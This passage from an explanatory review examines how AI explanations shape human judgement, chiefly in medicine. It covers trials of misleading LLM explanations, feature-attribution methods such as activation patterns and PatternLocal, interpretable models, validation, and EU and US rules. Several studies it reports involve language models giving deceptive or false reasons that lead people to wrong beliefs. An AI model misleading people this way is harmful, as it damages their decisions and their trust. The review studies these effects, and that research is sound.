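Students who started with the right answer lost the most. When the AI contradicted them, they ended with 35.7% on the correct drug if they saw only the advice, and 21.3% if they also saw the reasons. Adding probabilities to the advice, such as "70% B, 30% A", did not protect the students. Seeing reasons for wrong advice lowered their results by 6.6 points with the probabilities and 3.1 points without, a difference within the margin of error.

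The formula predicts this pattern, but so does the simpler explanation that students learn from what they read. A true fact about a drug helps them choose it, while a false or irrelevant one misleads them, however fluent the writing. The students also trusted the AI too much even when it gave no reasons. Khanna and colleagues calculated, from how far the students changed their minds, that they treated correct advice as if it came from an AI that was 84% accurate, or 88% accurate when they saw reasons.

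### False reasons written to persuade

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found harm from misleading explanations and no significant benefit from correct ones. They randomly assigned 111 medical students, who had not yet started their main clinical training, to answer 25 exam questions with no explanation, a correct one or a misleading one. Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, gives these results:

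| Explanation | Correct answers | Average confidence (scale of 1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.42 |
| Correct | 23% | 1.90 |
| Misleading | 9% | 1.92 |

Correct and misleading explanations made students more confident by about the same amount, which fits the idea that people respond more to being given reasons than to whether those reasons are true. But correct explanations raised the share of right answers by only two percentage points, while Solan's figures imply that students given misleading explanations chose the wrong option these promoted about 64% of the time, compared with 20% in the group without explanations. This difference is surprising because students without explanations did about as well as someone guessing among five options, so one would expect them to follow any guidance they got.

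A journal editorial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, describes the correct explanations as rigorously verified, so errors in them can't account for this. Perhaps the misleading explanations pointed to one option more plainly than the correct ones did. If so, the trial is good evidence that false reasons can steer novices, but not that they are more persuasive than true ones. The researchers also made the misleading explanations wrong on purpose, so the trial can't show how much harm a model's ordinary mistakes would do.

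A wrong answer misleads people even without a reason. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the answer separately from the effect of the reason. They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw feedback from an AI and could change their ratings. Some saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason that GPT-3 had written.

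A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a false reason increased these effects by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points, so the label accounted for about 70% of the total change in each case. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly less misled. Reasons that didn't logically support the label were less convincing.

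Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Part of the reason may be that someone who already believes a true headline can't become much more convinced of it but can be talked out of it. Headlines are easier to judge than diagnoses in one respect, because most people know something about the news.

### Readers who can check the reasons

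Medical training seems to make people harder to mislead. The dermatology study in *Nature Medicine*, which had nearly 800 participants, found that people with little medical knowledge were the most easily misled. It also compared a language model's written reasons with heatmaps, similar images and predictions without explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that written reasons raised lay people's accuracy the most when the AI was right, by about 13%, and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong, by about 21%. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people found vague or generic reasons more convincing.

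Primary care doctors kept their accuracy when the AI was wrong, although written reasons also helped them less than any other kind of explanation. Comparing them with lay people is not quite fair, because lay people only had to decide whether a mole was cancerous, while doctors had to list possible diagnoses. Medical students are a better comparison because they did the same task as the doctors, and they deferred to wrong advice more often.

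For specialists, the format of an explanation may matter more than whether there is one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their own diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

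| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis with wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list), 80% (anywhere on list) | 2.5 points | 80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues think the visible steps helped radiologists notice mistakes. The last column gives limited support for this view. Radiologists who saw the steps followed wrong diagnoses far less often than those who saw a list of diagnoses, but no less often than those who saw a single diagnosis with hardly any reasons.

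A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that the step-by-step output was right more often. On the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists scored about 90% with the single diagnosis, 96% with the list and 94% with the steps, and the steps had no significant advantage. However, this comparison excludes the cases where the output made the most difference, and another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors still favoured the steps. The trial is evidence that step-by-step reasons don't necessarily make specialists more gullible. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so they would have gained more by following it more often.

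The trial also provides evidence about unjustified mistrust, because GPT-4 sometimes gave wrong reasons for a correct diagnosis. With the list, radiologists accepted 88% of correct diagnoses when the reasons were correct and 75% when they were wrong. With the single diagnosis, the figures were 90% and 81%. With step-by-step reasoning, wrong reasons did not lower acceptance, which was 94% when the reasons were wrong and 91% when they were correct. The correct and wrong reasons concerned different patients, so harder cases could explain the drops.

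### Traces, summaries and defences of the answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who couldn't check a model's answers themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Everyone saw answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which was right on four of the eight. Four of the five groups also saw some kind of explanation. Participants then judged whether each answer was correct.

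| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided reasons make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures don't support this for traces, which made people accept more right answers and no more wrong ones. One-sided reasons increased acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, and two-sided reasons reduced it by about seven. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

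The experiment also roughly tests the assumption that good explanations are equally common for right and wrong answers. People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. The published figures imply that about 55% and 44% of these answers, respectively, were correct. A trace that seemed helpful was therefore a weak sign of a correct answer, but people treated it as a strong one. They rated the trace after judging the answer, though, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

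People were poor judges of which text explained the model. They rated the one-sided reasons as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, and the traces as the least helpful in 57%. But DeepSeek R1 had generated the traces on the way to its answers, while a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided reasons afterwards.

### Newer models

These experiments on readers used GPT-3 for the headlines, GPT-4 for the radiologists, GPT-4o for the prescriptions and DeepSeek R1 for the exam problems, among other models. Developers have since released much stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues tested more recent models, but with AI predictors instead of human readers, and the strongest models available at the end of 2026 are newer than those they tested.

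Khanna and colleagues expect better models to make the problem worse, because they will write more persuasive reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones. But better models will also give fewer wrong answers. If the AI in the drug example were right 95% of the time, its recommendation alone would raise the doctor's belief in drug B from 30% to 97%, and adding the explanation would raise it only to 98.5%. If that recommendation were wrong, the doctor's belief in drug A, which she had rightly favoured, would fall to 3% without the explanation and 1% with it.

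## What prevents or corrects false beliefs

The most direct way to keep a doctor from misreading a suppressor's score is to give the suppressor a score of zero. Where that isn't possible, a hospital can choose a simpler model, stop showing explanations, teach its staff to read them, or help doctors find out when they believe something false. Researchers have tried some of these remedies on people, but others have worked only on artificial data or are still proposals.

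### Scores that leave out suppressors

In 2014 Haufe and other researchers proposed the activation pattern, a way to score the features of a model that is a weighted sum. Each feature's score is its covariance with the model's output across all patients:

$$a_j=\operatorname{Cov}(X_j,f(X))$$

The covariance is positive if patients with high values of the feature tend to get high outputs, negative if they tend to get low ones, and zero if there is no such trend. In the two-feature case (Example A), the best model's output is $f=X_1-(c\,s_1/s_2)X_2$. The two features have a covariance of $c\,s_1s_2$, and $X_2$ has a variance of $s_2^2$, so

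$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_2,f)=c\,s_1s_2-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,s_2^2=0$$

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_1,f)=1+s_1^2-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,c\,s_1s_2=1+s_1^2(1-c^2)$$

With the numbers used earlier, $X_1$ scores about 1.29 and the suppressor, $X_2$, scores zero, as Wilming and colleagues also found. The model uses $X_2$ to cancel noise, and the resulting output no longer varies with $X_2$. In the blood pressure example, the output is the excess over the normal level for the patient's age. This excess is unrelated to age, so age would also score zero and no longer look protective.

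The activation pattern gives each feature one score for all patients, and covariance measures only straight-line trends. The method therefore scores both features zero in Martin and Haufe's example, where the two matter only in combination.

Gjølbye and colleagues designed PatternLocal for models that are not weighted sums. It starts from the weights that LIME or a similar method finds for one case. It then goes back to the training data, gives more weight to examples that resemble the case, and measures how each feature varies among them with the output of LIME's weighted sum:

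$$a_j=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{near}}(X_j,\tilde y)}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{near}}(\tilde y)+\lambda}$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the output of the weighted sum, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the result stable when there are few similar examples.

They tried it on the outcome described earlier that depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. The first feature is the first signal plus noise, the second is the second signal minus the same noise, and the third is only the noise. For a case where the signals are 2 and 1, the local weights are in the proportion 1 to 2 to 1, so the noise looks as important as the first feature. But the noise has covariances of $\sigma^2$, $-\sigma^2$ and $\sigma^2$ with the three features, where $\sigma^2$ is its variance. Its PatternLocal score is therefore proportional to

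$$1\times\sigma^2-2\times\sigma^2+1\times\sigma^2=0$$

The score was also almost zero in a simulation. The calculation assumes that the similar examples show the same correlations as the whole dataset, which is true only if "similar" is defined fairly loosely. The correlations largely disappear among examples almost identical to the case, so PatternLocal returns roughly the weights it started with. But a looser definition mixes in cases for which other features matter.

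On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat all the other methods in the sign task and in the moving task with plain noise. In the moving task with blurred noise, it was no better than simple edge filters, and sometimes worse. On brain scans with artificial lesions, its highlights matched the lesions better than LIME's in the examples that Gjølbye and colleagues show. They tuned every method's settings against known answers on a separate set of images, which makes the comparison fair. A hospital with real scans has no known answers, so it might not get results this good.

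PatternLocal also needs representative training data close to each new case. The manufacturer has such data, but privacy rules may prevent a hospital from getting it, and a patient with a rare condition may have no close match. The images must also line up with one another, which is realistic for standard medical views but not for ordinary photographs. Gjølbye and colleagues advise treating the heatmaps as suggestive. They tested the scores but not how people interpret them, so we don't yet know whether doctors who use PatternLocal form fewer false beliefs.

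### What a zero score hides

A score of zero for age suits a doctor who wants to learn about the disease, but it could mislead other people. A developer looking for features to remove might delete age and make the model worse. If a nurse enters the wrong age, the output will be wrong too, and a screen that shows zero importance for age gives the nurse no reason to check the entry.

In the hiring example, men and women have the same average output, so the activation pattern would give sex a score of zero, even though the model subtracts five points from every woman's test result. A regulator would need to know about the subtraction to judge whether it is fair.

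Haufe and colleagues conclude that no single explanation can meet the needs of developers, doctors and regulators. A screen could show two scores, one for how much the model uses a feature and one for how strongly the feature is associated with the disease. Doctors would then have to understand why a model uses a feature unrelated to the disease, which they might find harder than reading one score.

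### Models simple enough to read

In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. A separate explanation that matched the model in every case could replace the model, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. Rudin also argued that simpler models need not be less accurate, especially when the features are meaningful, such as age or a laboratory value.

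*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes scoring systems, which add up a few points for each patient, as a type of linear model, and linear models as a type of additive model. Caruana and colleagues used an additive model, with a separate curve for each feature, for pneumonia. They could see that the model counted asthma as protective and could correct it, which supports Rudin's argument.

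The main reply is that people can read a model's weights without knowing what they mean. Haufe and colleagues give an even simpler case than Example A. In their case, $X_1=Y-X_2$, and $X_2$ is unrelated to the outcome $Y$. The best model is $X_1+X_2$, which equals $Y$ exactly. Both weights are 1, which is easy to read, but the model uses $X_2$ only to cancel out the noise in $X_1$. If the features were two independent signs of a disease, the same weights would mean that the model adds up two pieces of evidence. To tell these cases apart, the reader needs to know how the features are related, and the model doesn't contain that information. Wilming and colleagues say that such examples refute the common view that linear models are easy to interpret.

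That claim may be too strong. A doctor who sees the formula "blood pressure minus 100 minus half the age", and knows that blood pressure rises with age, can fairly easily see why it subtracts half the age. A list of SHAP scores hides this connection by scoring age and blood pressure separately. But the doctor has to supply the medical knowledge, so a readable formula helps least with poorly understood diseases. Haufe and colleagues accept that a model with few features at least leaves fewer to investigate.

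Additive models are also hard to interpret when their features are correlated, because two curves can partly cancel each other out and neither can be read alone. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) train such models with a penalty on correlations between the features' contributions. In their experiments, this made the importance scores more stable with little loss of accuracy. The penalty would work less well for a suppressor, which is useful because its contribution cancels part of another feature's. In Example A, a linear model could reduce the penalty to zero only by dropping one of the features, which would make it less accurate.

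There is also little evidence that interpretable models improve decisions about individual cases. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites two studies that found no significant difference between giving people an interpretable model and giving them a separate explanation. The evidence that simple models help is stronger for developers and auditors, who have time to study a model before anyone uses it on patients.

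### Validation instead of explanations

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that doctors should not rely on explanations of individual predictions. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model's prediction, but not what about that part mattered. Doctors have to guess, and they tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. The three recommended thorough validation instead, measuring how often a model is right, including on patients from other hospitals. They also cautioned against requiring explanations for AI in clinics. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials support their use, without knowing exactly how the drugs work.

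Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They want qualified experts to test AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify systems on that basis. They distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence in a system, from reliance, which a good record can justify even if nobody understands how the system works. Ghassemi and Haufe are both co-authors. They warn that attempts to reform the field may add to its confusion, although Haufe and colleagues elsewhere propose to reform it by defining precisely what information each explanation should give its user.

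Removing the explanation stops a doctor from learning something false from it, but validation can miss problems too. A model that detects drainage tubes instead of collapsed lungs can pass a test at any hospital where most patients with a collapsed lung already have a tube, and a heatmap may be the quickest way for a developer to notice the error. Once doctors act on a model, its measured accuracy can improve because patients are doing worse, as in the radiotherapy example. Validation also measures accuracy across a group, so if a model is right for 90% of patients, the doctor still doesn't know whether it is right for the next one.

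A confidence score for each patient can partly fill the last gap. In Chapagai and colleagues' tests, the score was usually more informative than the heatmap.

Later experiments with doctors don't settle whether AI predictions should come with explanations. The dermatology study in *Nature Medicine* supports leaving explanations out, while the trials with melanomas and head scans support including them.

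### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld's account may explain the mixed results. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that it hardly matters whether the explanation describes the model faithfully. For example, a person given only an AI's answer that there is a way through a maze has to solve the maze or trust the answer. If the AI also draws the path, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall.

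They list 29 experimental comparisons and ask in which of them people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone:

| Did the explanation let people check the answer? | Comparisons | Team did better than both |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3, though the AI's confidence score alone worked as well |

Most of the 24 used feature attributions, including one on the treatment of sepsis. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, after the results had been published. None of the five successes involved medicine; the tasks were trivia, questions about texts, multiple-choice questions and mazes.

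The account fits the medical experiments fairly well. A mark around a suspected bleed shows a radiologist where to look, and the radiologist can then check whether there is blood. A score of +16 for breathing rate gives a doctor nothing to check except the breathing rate, which was already in the record. The account also suggests that a mark can help confirm that something is there but can't show that a scan is clear, just as one blocked path doesn't prove that a maze has no exit.

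### Teaching people what an explanation can't tell them

People sometimes misread an explanation because they use it to answer a question it doesn't cover. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without AI training about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Several of them saw that a feature had a negative score and concluded that the applicant should increase that feature's value. But the score describes only the effect of the current value, so it doesn't show what would happen if the value changed.

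Showing people more explanations didn't correct their false beliefs. Participants who could see three types of explanation side by side tended to pick a favourite and use it for every question. If another explanation seemed to agree, they took this as confirmation, even when their first reading was wrong. A chatbot that answered their questions with a more suitable explanation often failed to correct them too, because it never told them what was wrong with their original reasoning.

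Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and supplies one that can. They tested it on 316 people recruited online. Some saw SHAP scores, and others saw curves showing how the prediction would change as one feature changed. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then worked without a chatbot to answer ten questions about two new applicants. The right answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

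| Help during practice | SHAP: answerable questions right | SHAP: unanswerable questions right | Curves: unanswerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplies a better explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who used the chatbot did better on the answerable questions, which suggests that it didn't simply teach them to answer "cannot tell" more often, since that would have lowered their scores on those questions. Practice may account for part of the gain, because chatbot users spent about 16 minutes on the study and people without a chatbot spent about ten. The test came straight after the practice, so the study doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

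The questions were all about the AI, such as whether its score would rise if a certain feature increased, and none were about whether the feature affects how people repay their debts. The study therefore didn't test the mistake that matters most in medicine, which is to take a score as a fact about the disease. Tešić and Hahn's salary experiment came closer to testing this mistake, and a short note about correlation and cause removed the small effect of the explanations. Neither study involved doctors. People using the full version of the chatbot also spent more than seven minutes with it and asked roughly 12 questions, which would suit a training course better than a busy ward.

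### Changing when and how people see the advice

A hospital could ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before the software shows its answer. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which seeing an explanation first anchored people's judgement, and the dermatology study suggests the same. But doctors who have committed to a diagnosis may not change it, like the neurosurgeons who kept most of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Judging first therefore makes most sense when the doctor is at least as accurate as the AI. It may also do little about false beliefs that build up over many cases, since practising without the AI didn't protect Vicente and Matute's participants from its error.

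Another option is to show reasons both for and against an answer. The benefit in the study with engineering exam problems was small and could easily be due to chance, so the idea needs a larger trial, preferably with readers who know the subject.

### Showing doctors the patients they didn't treat

Vinas and colleagues' experiments with false labels showed that outcome feedback is not enough by itself. A hospital could also give its doctors a regular report comparing the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients in each group.

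The evidence for this proposal is indirect. Asking students repeatedly about untreated patients only slightly weakened their belief in a useless drug. Comparing treated and untreated patients would also be less reliable on a real ward than in an experiment, because doctors have reasons for leaving some patients untreated.

Random selection can remove those reasons. In the earlier example of a doctor who believes that old age protects against a disease, 600 of the 1,000 older patients go untested. Testing 300 of these at random should find about 30 cases if the disease is equally common at all ages, and about 15 if it is half as common in older people, as the doctor thinks. Luck is unlikely to produce a difference that large. The clinic would have to test 300 people whom the doctor considers low-risk, which is easier to justify for a cheap blood test than for a biopsy. For a question about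 a treatment, the equivalent is a randomised trial, with the patients' consent.

### EU and US rules

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. High-risk systems include many medical devices, as well as AI used in hiring, lending and courts. The Act also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

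The Act doesn't prescribe any method of explanation, so a company could try to meet the duty with a list of SHAP scores. That may be enough if a correct interpretation means knowing which inputs moved the output, but if it means not drawing false conclusions about the patient, the list could make such conclusions more likely.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

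| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment also weakened the Act's training requirement. Every organisation that provides or uses AI used to have to ensure that its staff understood it sufficiently. Now the organisation only has to take measures to support that understanding, so a hospital has a weaker legal reason to train doctors to read explanations. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for a product if other EU law on that product protects people equally well. In December 2025 the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out changes to medical-device law and to the AI Act's list of product laws, so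 the rules for medical AI could change again before 2028.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment gave more time without fixing it. The extra time could still help if it is used to define what a correct interpretation is.

In the United States, the question of what a doctor can review helps to decide whether software counts as a medical device at all. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation on guidance that the agency issued in January 2026, the software or its labelling should give them:

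- the software's purpose and intended users
- the medical information it needs as input
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated it, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies
- relevant information about the individual patient, including what is not known.

This is closer to the argument for validation than to a demand for feature scores, which the list doesn't mention. The FDA also warns against overloading doctors with information and recommends starting with the details that matter most for the decision.

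The condition doesn't cover most of the systems that produce heatmaps, because software that analyses medical images is a device however well it explains its output. Software that raises an alarm about sepsis is also a device, because a doctor who has to act at once has no time for review. The FDA applies this reasoning even to simple risk scores. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can be exempt from regulation as a device, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

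The FDA, like the EU, is mainly concerned that doctors will follow software too readily. Its presentation describes how automation bias can lead doctors to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. The presentation doesn't mention doctors who reject correct advice because the explanation looks wrong.
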